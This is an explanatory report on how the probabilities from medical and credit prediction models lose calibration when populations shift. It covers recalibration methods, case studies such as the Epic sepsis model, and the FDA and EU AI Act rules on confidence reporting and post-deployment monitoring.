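# Regulatory requirements for confidence reporting and post-deployment recalibration of AI

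## What do confidence reporting and recalibration mean?

Many AI systems give their answers as probabilities. A hospital tool may put a patient's risk of dying within a month at 12%, and a lender's model may put a borrower's chance of default at 3%. Doctors and lenders usually act on these figures by comparing them with a cut-off. Confidence reporting means disclosing how certain an individual output is, or how certain the maker can be of the model's overall performance. Recalibration means adjusting a model's probabilities to match outcomes in the population where it is now used. Rules on medical devices, bank models and, in the European Union, high-risk AI systems affect both practices, but their legal force varies widely.

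Such rules are needed because a model learns its probabilities from one particular population. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that disease rates differ between hospitals and regions, and that referral habits and treatments change over the years. Specialists call any such difference distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time. A model can therefore be right in one hospital and wrong in the next without any change to its code, as field studies have found.

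### Two kinds of uncertainty

Output confidence is a probability, interval or confidence level attached to a single output, such as a prediction about one patient or one loan. Performance uncertainty concerns the model as a whole, for example the margin of error around its measured sensitivity (the share of true cases it detects).

The CRASH calculator, which estimates outcomes after a traumatic brain injury, provides output confidence. In an example from *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025), it gives a hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The interval reflects the finite number of patients used to build the model, since a different sample of the same size would have produced a somewhat different prediction. Most clinical models give only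 the single figure. Riley and colleagues think developers should generally quantify this uncertainty, but they would not show it to every patient by default because a risk estimate alone is already hard to explain.

ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, illustrates performance uncertainty. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) tested the model on data from 894 women. It measured ADNEX's ability to rank malignant above benign tumours at 0.91, where 1 is perfect, with a confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93. This narrow interval describes uncertainty about the model's overall score, not how much to trust the risk computed for any one woman.

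A rule may require one kind of confidence reporting without requiring the other. If it only requires makers to publish sensitivity with a confidence interval, doctors still won't know how certain an output is for a particular patient. A maker could also print a required probability beside each output without anyone having checked whether those probabilities are accurate.

The gap between the two can be very large. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The models differed in their training sample, modelling method, measurement definitions and the hospital that supplied the data. On average they ranked patients about as well as models that differed only in their training sample. Yet the middle 95% of the risk estimates for a single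 patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, even with 10,000 training patients per model, and for one patient they spanned 99 points. More data shrank only the part of the spread that came from sampling, from 22 points at 400 patients to 4 points at 10,000. An interval like the one CRASH prints covers only the sampling part. The 39-point figure depends on which variations the researchers included, but it is more likely too low than too high, because they left out an obvious one, the choice of predictors.

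Conventional confidence intervals for a model's performance reflect only the size of the test sample and treat the model's predictions as exact. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley, 2026) separates this sampling uncertainty from uncertainty in the model itself. In its case study, model uncertainty made up 12% of the total variance for the Brier score and 78% for the calibration slope, two common performance measures. For the slope, the conventional interval would have been about half as wide as an interval that included both sources of uncertainty.

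### Calibration and discrimination

Write f(X) for the probability that a model gives to a case with characteristics X, and let Y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model is calibrated when

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every value p that it outputs. In words: take all the cases to which the model gave 20%, and about 20% of them turn out positive. The definition presupposes an outcome that someone can later observe, which is simple for a biopsy and much harder for a free-text answer from a language model. It is also a statement about groups. A model that gave every patient the average risk would satisfy it and be useless for choosing whom to treat.

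Discrimination is the ability to rank positive cases above negative ones. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, or AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, even though the predicted probability for a woman almost certain to have cancer would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

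Two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk show that models with similar discrimination can differ in calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a validation on two million patients in which NICE Framingham had an AUC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206. A regulator who looked only at discrimination would have slightly preferred NICE Framingham, even though it would select almost twice as many men because it overestimated their risk.

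### How to measure calibration

Five measures recur in validation studies and in makers' documents.

| Measure | What it computes | Ideal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio | Number of events divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities | 1 | Errors in opposite directions cancel out |
| Calibration intercept | The shift, in log-odds, that would bring predictions into line on average | 0 | Same cancelling, and harder to interpret |
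| Calibration slope | The spread of predictions: below 1 they are too extreme, above 1 too timid | 1 | Blind to an error in the overall level |
| Brier score | Mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (0 or 1) | 0 | Mixes calibration with discrimination and depends on how common the event is |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between predicted and observed rates across bins of predictions | 0 | Changes with the choice of bins and is biased in finite samples |

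ADNEX ranked patients well, but its O:E ratio in the 894 women was 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. Its calibration slope of 0.93 was close to the ideal of 1, so the error was almost entirely that its predicted risks were too low overall.

The Brier score is the easiest of the five to misread. *ITU-DESC* (2026), which describes a dementia risk score, reports a Brier score of 0.021 in a group where 2.27% developed the disease. That is only slightly better than the 0.022 that a forecast giving everybody the average risk would have scored, even though it is close to 0, the perfect score.

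Even a good intercept and slope do not guarantee that the probabilities are right across the whole range. Statisticians therefore prefer a calibration plot, a curve of observed against predicted risk, but a precise curve requires a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. If 5% of patients have the disease, that means about 4,000 patients, more than many single sites could collect in a reasonable time.

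### A change in prevalence

Suppose a general practice where 5% of patients have a disease adopts a diagnostic model built in a specialist clinic where 20% have it. Nothing else differs, so the disease produces the same symptoms and test results in both places. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this prior probability shift and notes that Bayes' rule corrects it without a new model.

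The calculation runs on odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability of its absence. At 20% prevalence the odds of disease are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and at 5% they are 0.05/0.95 = 0.053. The evidence from each patient's symptoms carries the same weight as before, so only the starting odds change, and every stated odds must shrink by the same factor:

correct odds = stated odds × (0.053 / 0.25) = stated odds × 0.21

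A stated probability of 50% means odds of 1. Multiplying those odds by 0.21 gives a probability of about 17%. The same adjustment changes a stated 80% to 46% and a stated 20% to 5%. The ranking of patients does not change, so monitoring only AUROC would not reveal a problem.

The same arithmetic applies to a yes-or-no test. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning it catches 90% of the sick and clears 90% of the healthy. Among 1,000 clinic patients, it flags 180 of the 200 sick and 80 of the 800 healthy, so 69% of its positives are correct. Among 1,000 patients in the general practice, it flags 45 of the 50 sick and 95 of the 950 healthy, so only 32% of its positives are correct, even though the sensitivity and specificity on its label are accurate in both places.

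In *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, van Amsterdam (2024) argues that whether only prevalence changes depends on the direction of cause and effect. In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms, so a new mix of patients means a new disease rate. The model's discrimination (how well it ranks patients by risk) holds, but its calibration shifts. In prognosis, the patient's characteristics, such as age, help to cause the later event. If the new patients are older, for example, a good model already reflects their higher risk, so its calibration holds while its discrimination changes. Applying the prevalence correction here would count the same difference twice. The argument follows from its assumptions, but van Amsterdam's empirical check included little evidence on diagnosis, since only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models.

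The assumption can also fail for diagnostic models. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients with a disease prevalence of 31% and tested in Innsbruck, where the prevalence was 44%. The prevalence correction would have multiplied every patient's odds by about 1.75. But the model's predicted risks in Innsbruck were too extreme (calibration slope 0.63) and already too high, so the correction would have increased the overestimation.

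The correction helps where the assumption roughly holds. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes a research tool that predicts antibiotic resistance before laboratory results arrive and lets users enter their own hospital's resistance rate. In a simulated population with 40% resistance, the correction cut the median ECE from 0.20 to 0.06. On data from real hospitals held out of training, it helped in 15 of 20 comparisons, and the average ECE fell modestly, from 0.044 to 0.033. That test used the hospital's actual resistance rate in the same data, whereas a real user would have to rely on past records.

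### The ladder of corrections

The prevalence correction is one of several remedies, which range from leaving the model unchanged to replacing it. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (Ebrahim, El-Kotory and Hussein, 2026) matches each type of error to the smallest change to the model that removes it. Choosing a remedy first requires detecting the error. By the paper's formula, detecting an average error of two percentage points with 80% probability can take data from nearly 1,800 patients when the event rate is 10%.

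Moving the decision threshold changes what people do with a probability but not the probability itself, so it does not help a patient who reads the number on the screen. In the example above, a practice that wanted to act at a true risk of 50% would have to act at a stated risk of 83%. Choosing the threshold requires knowing the local prevalence and judging how bad each type of mistake is. A maker cannot set it once and for all. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) found that thresholds tuned on development data did not carry over to data with a different prevalence.

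Updating the intercept adds the same constant to the log-odds of every prediction, as the prevalence correction does. It requires the local event rate or, preferably, a sample of local patients with known outcomes. It corrects the overall level of the predictions but not their spread.

Logistic recalibration adjusts both by replacing each log-odds with a + b × (old log-odds), where a and b are estimated from local outcomes. Machine-learning engineers call this Platt scaling and often use a simpler variant, temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by a single number. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found temperature scaling surprisingly effective against the miscalibration of neural networks, but it cannot correct for a change in prevalence. A probability of 50% has a log-odds of zero, which stays zero when divided by any number, so temperature scaling would leave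 the 50% in the example at 50% when it should be 17%. Godau and colleagues confirmed this failure across 30 medical imaging tasks and solved it by adding a constant for each class and weighting by the local prevalence. A maker's statement that it has "recalibrated" a model is therefore of little use unless it also names the method.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) used simulations, where every patient's true risk was known, to test how many local patients recalibration needs. For models developed on 500 patients, recalibration on 100 local patients made predictions worse; in one case the average error rose from 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Recalibration on 500 local patients worked much better. In real stroke data, where the event rate was 80% in one population and 55% in the other, recalibration cut the estimated average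 error from more than 20 points to about 2. Isotonic regression, a more flexible method, did worst at both sample sizes. Recalibration also slightly worsened models developed on 3,000 patients from the same population, because it added noise to probabilities that were already good. The figure of 500 is only a rough guide because it comes from one set of designs, but the results are evidence against requiring recalibration on a fixed schedule regardless of whether a model has drifted.

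None of these methods can improve discrimination, because they keep patients in the same order. They also can't correct errors that differ between patients with the same score. Suppose a model gives 30% to two equally large groups whose true risks are 20% and 40%. The score matches the average risk across both groups but is wrong for each of them, and these methods would replace it with the same new score for both.

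That requires refitting, which keeps the model's form but re-estimates the weight of each predictor. Refitting needs local patients' predictors as well as their outcomes, and it needs more patients than recalibration does. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that refitting or revising a model never outperformed recalibration in its data and often needed substantially more patients to perform as well. But refitting improved calibration in Innsbruck, where 4,888 patients were available.

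Retraining is the most extensive update because it builds a new model, perhaps with new predictors or a new architecture. Only retraining can add information that the old model lacked. It also doesn't guarantee calibration. In Ebrahim's simulations, even with 3,000 patients and an event rate of 10% or 30%, the better methods produced a tolerably calibrated model in only 63% to 83% of samples. A retrained model needs the same checks as a new one, which is one reason regulators may care whether a maker has adjusted two numbers or replaced the whole product.

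### Three regimes, and what binds

Medical device regulators judge a product against the purpose its maker specifies and decide which later changes need a new authorisation. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems in areas such as education and law enforcement, and also covers many medical devices. Financial rules apply to banks' models through capital requirements, which can make an inaccurate risk model expensive, and through supervisors' guidance on validating and monitoring them.

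Only some texts in each regime are legally binding. Breaking a binding law or regulation has legal consequences, such as a fine or loss of market access. Guidance explains how an authority thinks a firm should meet its obligations. A firm may meet them another way, but it may have to defend that choice to the authority. A proposal is not binding until a legislature or agency adopts it.

Article 15 of the AI Act legally requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but it prescribes no metric or numerical threshold, as Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*. "Accuracy" here means how well a system performs its intended task in general. Providers must list the metrics they used and justify them. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies are still writing, are meant to supply the detail. Using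 them will be voluntary. A firm that follows an adopted standard will be presumed to comply, but the standard does not replace the law. A provider might therefore document excellent discrimination and leave out calibration, and an enforcement authority would have to decide whether that was "appropriate".

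## How far does calibration slip when a model moves to a new site or population?

A provider that reports only discrimination leaves out calibration, which usually deteriorates first. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. The data cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. At the end, 2.8% died and the average prediction was 7.6%, nearly three times the actual rate. The AUROC, which measures discrimination, moved between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline.

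Moving a model to a new site can worsen its calibration as much as years of use can. Van Calster and colleagues also describe a model for predicting death from Covid-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Overall, there were 35% fewer deaths than the model predicted (an O:E ratio of 0.65). But the ratio expected in a new group ranged from 0.23 to 1.89, or from less than a quarter of the predicted deaths to almost twice as many. A hospital adopting the model could not have known whether it would overestimate or underestimate risk there.

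### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known failure of this kind involves a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic record software to US hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported, and its calibration was also poor. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. By the study's counts, only about one in eight alerts was for a patient with sepsis.

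Part of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted Epic's analysis on its own terms but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which is not the definition that matters to patients. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs for the same model that ranged between hospitals from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

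Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at every site. But the score threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

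A doctor also cannot safely read the score as a percentage, although it runs from 0 to 100. Of the Emory patients who reached the threshold of 37, only 25% developed sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, 20% of the patients who reached the threshold of 35 did. The study's main results table contains no measure of calibration; the calibration plots are in a supplement. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

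### Kidney injury at veterans' hospitals

Some of the most thorough evidence on drift over time comes from the national patient records of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from patients admitted in 2003 and tested each on the next nine years of admissions. AUROCs stayed at roughly 0.75, but the share of patients who suffered a kidney injury in hospital fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and all seven models overestimated the risk. The overestimate grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. The researchers used old records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions and the models' own influence cannot explain the drift.

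Newer methods are not immune to calibration loss. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), every method also lost calibration when predicting death within 30 days of admission, and one type of regression drifted about as little as the random forest.

The department also uses such models to judge its own hospitals, by comparing each region's complications with the number a model predicts. *Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) examined one for kidney injury after cardiac catheterisation, a procedure in which doctors pass a thin tube into the heart. Over six years and 90,295 procedures, there were only 75% as many injuries as the original model predicted, so most of the department's 18 regions seemed to be doing better than expected. Against the updated model, 16 regions performed as expected and two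 fell increasingly short.

### Newer evidence from medicine and credit

Recent studies mostly show the same pattern. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* followed a model that predicts which children in an emergency department will need a hospital bed. Without updates, the model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.799 between 2019 and 2024, while its calibration error almost quadrupled, from 2.73 to 10.6 on the study's scale.

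*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied a model of severe tooth loss, built on a 2016 US telephone survey, to later rounds of the same survey. By 2024 the AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but there were 21% fewer cases than the model predicted. In another national survey, which examines people in person, there were 35% more cases than predicted, even though the AUROC was 0.868, slightly higher than at the start.

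A model's predictions can have the wrong spread as well as the wrong average level. *COMBIO* (2026) tested formulas for predicting sepsis and death in hospital, derived from one Boston hospital's records, on more than 93,000 intensive-care cases from many US hospitals. The calibration slopes were 0.69 and 0.70, so the predictions were too extreme. The AUROCs were about 0.70.

However, drift does not always build up steadily, so a model's age is a poor guide to whether it needs correction. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that models at two hospitals overestimated risk at first, but after one local recalibration their calibration error fluctuated over the years without a clear upward trend. Outside medicine, *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested the expectation that errors in predicting clicks on online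 advertisements grow with the time since training. In one test the error peaked in the first period after training, and in another it stayed flat.

Lenders have the same problem and often take longer to discover it, since a borrower may default years after taking out a loan. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) tested three types of credit model on data from a later period. AUROCs were modest, at 0.62 to 0.66, and the ECE was 7 to 8 percentage points. Recalibration cut the ECE to between 0.5 and 3 points. That reduction is a best case, because the recalibration used outcomes from the later period itself, which a lender would not have had when it made the loans.

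The credit study also gives a reason to be careful about blaming drift for poor calibration. Its random forest had a calibration slope of about 0.58 on data from the original setting and about 0.64 in the later period, so its predictions were too extreme from the beginning. Only a record of the model's starting performance could reveal that, because the later slope alone looks like the effect of a changed population.

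### Why calibration slips

A change in prevalence is the simplest cause. *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts dangerous swellings of the heart's arteries in children with Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels. The swellings occurred in 2.4% of the children in the Suzhou cohort and 9.7% in the Fuzhou cohort, a fourfold difference in the odds. The researchers attributed the model's miscalibration to this difference and corrected it by changing only the intercept. Falling rates of kidney injury also explain much of the drift in the veterans' hospitals, where Davis and colleagues found a strong link between those rates and the overestimates.

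A different mix of patients can cause errors that no single shift will correct. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the original sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. The new version also did worse at the two sites that consisted only of a specialist referral hospital. Wong and colleagues think this is partly because sepsis that begins in hospital is harder to predict than sepsis already present on arrival. The mix can also change suddenly. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, report that alerts from one sepsis model rose by 43% in the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, and its hospital temporarily switched it off. A lender that starts to serve a new group of borrowers runs a similar risk.

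Measurements can vary even among similar patients. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with similar characteristics, such as age and pain, whose images came from similar scanners and had the same priority, the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. A hospital that bought a new scanner could therefore get different predictions for the same patients. Clinicians also record information differently. Among those who examined women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20%, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

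The outcome itself may depend on local practice. *A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* predicts which patients will stay long in hospital after a repair of the aorta, the body's main artery. The model was almost perfectly calibrated where it was developed. At a second hospital its calibration intercept was 1.633 (confidence interval 0.905 to 2.361), so among patients with a stated risk of 20%, more than half could be expected to stay long. Even the lower end of the interval implies that the model greatly underestimated risk. The researchers suggest that differences in discharge policy, care after surgery or referrals were responsible.

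### When an alert prevents the outcome

When doctors act on a model's predictions, they can also change the outcomes a hospital later uses to check the model. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of a complication, and doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%. Without treatment, 300 of these patients would have the complication, as predicted. Treatment prevents half of those cases, leaving 150. The hospital therefore observes a rate of 15% against a prediction of 30%, but it would observe the same rate if the model were badly miscalibrated and the treatment useless.

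If the hospital then recalibrates the model to 15%, these patients fall below the threshold, doctors stop treating them, and the 300 complications return. The AUROC can mislead in the same way, because successful treatment makes high-risk patients look like low-risk ones in the records. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody observes what would have happened without the intervention.

An alert can also make a model look better than it is. In the 2026 sepsis study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if they showed signs of organ dysfunction and a clinician had ordered a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, so some patients may be counted partly because the model flagged them. A patient with sepsis whom neither the model nor the staff suspected would be counted as not having it.

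Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, but they suggest the effect was small because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old one. Neither reason rules out a larger effect. The rate could have stayed the same even if different patients were labeled as having sepsis, and the old alerts may already have influenced the historical rate. A cleaner test would have run both versions without showing doctors the scores, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. According to the study, the problem has no standard solution.

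A duty to compare predictions with outcomes therefore needs to be paired with a record of which patients triggered an alert, whether staff saw it and what treatment followed. Even with those records, separating the effect of treatment from model error requires assumptions about how those patients would have fared untreated. Lenders also have missing outcomes, since they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

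### Does local recalibration repair the damage?

Recalibration usually corrects the slip when there are enough recent outcomes and the model still ranks patients correctly by risk. *External validation of machine learning models for estimation of mortality* tested models that predict death after a hip fracture on 5,055 patients, who died less often than the patients used to build the models. After recalibration, the predictions matched the outcomes well. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* updated a survival model for hospital patients with Covid-19 whenever its average error over the latest 2,000 patients exceeded three percentage points. All the updating methods cut the error by about ten points compared with no update, and changing only the intercept worked almost as well as changing the slope too.

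Retraining is worthwhile when a model has become worse at ranking patients by risk. *Multicenter validation and updating of the ELDER-ICU model for severity assessment* (2026) found that recalibration improved the predicted probabilities of a model for elderly intensive-care patients across the study's sites. Retraining also raised the AUROC at the sites in South Korea and China, by 0.066 and 0.076 respectively.

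Retraining a model on too few patients can be worse than not updating it. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* started with a model that predicted death within a year of a lung transplant, built on 2,853 US patients from 2007 to 2009. Mortality then fell from 17.8% to 13.2%. The researchers simulated updates on patients from 2010 to 2015, each using only the data that had arrived since the previous update.

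| Strategy | Numbers re-estimated | Brier score, quarterly updates | AUROC, quarterly updates | Calibration slope, quarterly updates | Calibration slope, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0 | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.791 | 0.791 |
| Intercept | 1 | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.758 | 0.755 |
| Intercept and slope | 2 | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.771 | 0.802 |
| Refit | 15 | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.021 | 0.570 |

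Each quarter supplied about 456 patients, of whom about 60 had died. That was enough data to adjust one or two parameters but far too little to re-estimate 15. The refitted model's slope of 0.021 means that its predictions were far too extreme, and it also ranked patients less well than the original model. All the updates would do worse in practice than in this simulation, because the researchers updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, whereas a real transplant programme would have had to wait a year to learn who had survived.

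Frequent retraining can work when outcomes arrive quickly, as in an emergency department, where staff know within hours whether a child was admitted. In 2024, weekly retraining kept the paediatric model's AUROC at 0.838 and its calibration error at 1.78, compared with 10.6 without updates. Over the whole period, monthly retraining did about as well as weekly.

Updating a model is harder when conditions change quickly. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* compared recalibration, refitting and a method that blends old and new data for a model that predicts death from Covid-19. No method was best in every period, and in the last period the original model had the best calibration intercept. An update fits the model to recent data, which in a pandemic may no longer reflect current conditions. The advertising study likewise found that recalibration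 usually helped a miscalibrated model but sometimes did harm.

In the study of cardiac catheterisation, Davis and colleagues compared updating a model on fixed dates with updating it in response to measured errors. Annual retraining replaced the model five times and brought the O:E ratio from 0.75 to 0.94. The other system monitored performance and chose the size of each correction. It retrained the model once, recalibrated it twice and brought the ratio to 1.01.

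Even a successful correction may help some patients more than others. In a 2025 study, Davis and colleagues tracked models that predict complications after surgery across more than 1.7 million operations on veterans between 2013 and 2023, and recalibrated them whenever monitoring detected a problem. In the pneumonia model, calibration had worsened for men but not for women, which had narrowed the calibration gap between them. The updates improved men's predictions more than women's, and in later years the gap was wider than it would have been without the updates. Men accounted for 91% of the operations, so a check of overall calibration would have shown only the improvement.

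## What must makers of medical AI disclose and monitor?

Separate results for men and women would have exposed the widening gap in the pneumonia model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, wants makers of medical AI to publish such breakdowns, but most of its detailed requests are still only advice. The fullest advice is in FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance that covers a device from design through years of use. The draft would affect a large market, as FDA's public list held more than 1,250 AI-enabled devices in July 2025, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank.

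How much the FDA can demand depends on how a device reaches the market. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence.

### What FDA recommends

In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, not a requirement. Under the draft, makers should print a confidence interval beside every performance estimate on the label, and they should normally judge a study's success by the interval rather than the single best estimate.

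FDA gives the example of an invented product that reads electrocardiograms and screens for "Disease X". Its maker tests it on 25,000 patients from five US health systems. To pass, the product must have a 95% confidence interval whose lower end is at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. It passes, with a sensitivity of 84% (interval 82.9% to 85%) and a positive predictive value of 55.3% (54.1% to 56.4%). A device with a measured sensitivity of 77% and an interval from 73% to 81% would fail, even though 77% is above the 75% target.

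Makers should also break results down by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, hospital and type of equipment. But FDA does not expect a maker to recruit enough members of a group for a statistically conclusive result unless the maker makes a specific claim about that group. The breakdown may therefore reveal little about small groups. In the invented study, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders make up 0.3% of patients, or about 75 people. If 20% of them have the disease, the group's sensitivity would be calculated from about 15 patients, and its interval would run from roughly 59% to 95%. For white patients, the margin would be about one percentage point either way. FDA left the subgroup intervals as placeholders in its example, but it tells makers to fill them in.

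The predictive value also depends on prevalence. FDA assumes that 20% of patients have Disease X, which gives 0.8 false alarms per true case. In a clinic where 5% have it, there would be nearly four, and the predictive value would fall from 55% to about 21%. A hospital can do this calculation itself if the label gives sensitivity and specificity, but the draft does not call for the maker to do it for populations other than the intended one.

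FDA asks for much less on output confidence. The maker's public summary should describe the statistical confidence of predictions "as applicable", and the label should explain what an output means. FDA says it wants information about the uncertainty of outputs to help its own reviewers interpret them. It suggests studies of repeatability (whether a patient gets the same result again with the same operator and device) and reproducibility (whether the result is the same with different ones). These studies cannot establish calibration, because a device could return 30% every time for patients whose real risk is 15%.

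In the draft's advice on testing, FDA says makers of prognostic tools may need a calibration analysis and lists calibration plots as one method for continuous risk scores. But the metrics it suggests for the label are AUROC, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values, likelihood ratios and counts of correct and incorrect results. A maker could therefore show FDA a calibration plot and follow the list for the label without giving hospitals any calibration results.

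FDA also offers a template for an optional model card, a short summary of what a model does, how well it works and where it may fail. FDA's only completed example, for imaginary software that detects Disease X, reports accuracy with uncertainty intervals and includes a warning that only 10% of the patients were under 40. The software reports to the doctor that the disease is present or unlikely, or that the recording is unusable, but it doesn't give a probability. The example therefore covers uncertainty about the model's overall performance but not confidence in individual outputs.

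### Monitoring in the draft

The FDA accepts that tests before sale cannot control every risk, because patients, diseases and input data change. In its view, a good monitoring plan tracks the model's performance and the likely causes of a decline, such as a new mix of patients, a change in disease prevalence, corrupted data or clinicians using the tool differently. The plan should also set out how the maker will deploy corrections and report its findings to users.

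In the Disease X example, each hospital first runs the software for a month on some of its patients, or supplies historical data, to measure local performance. The software then calculates its performance every six months and emails the hospital and the maker if the result leaves the expected range. All hospitals can read anonymised reports of successes and failures elsewhere.

That is a sensible design, but FDA does not explain where the outcomes would come from. Confirming Disease X requires an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In ordinary care, doctors would mostly scan patients who tested positive, so a hospital could learn how many positive results were correct but not how many sick patients the software missed. To estimate sensitivity, the hospital would also have to organise and pay for scans of some patients who tested negative.

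FDA's draft guidance would not require a monitoring plan for every device. It would have makers that "elect to employ" proactive monitoring to control risk describe it in detail. FDA generally does not require a plan for 510(k) devices, which include most AI devices, unless the rules for that device type already do. It may require monitoring for a new device type through the De Novo route, or as a condition of premarket approval.

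FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled software functions is not yet final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October 2026 that FDA had made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027. It had been on the second-tier B-list in FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026*. McCarty (2025), in *Device makers wary of FDA guidance for AI-enabled software functions*, reported that two major trade associations considered the draft at least somewhat redundant with existing guidance. The final version will still be nonbinding guidance.

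### What already binds US makers

The binding federal labelling rules are older and more general. They require directions that let a doctor, or a layperson if the device is sold without a prescription, use the device safely and for its intended purpose. These rules apply to AI just as they do to other medical devices, such as blood pressure cuffs, and do not specify a metric for predictive models. FDA presents clear information about the model and its performance as one way to comply.

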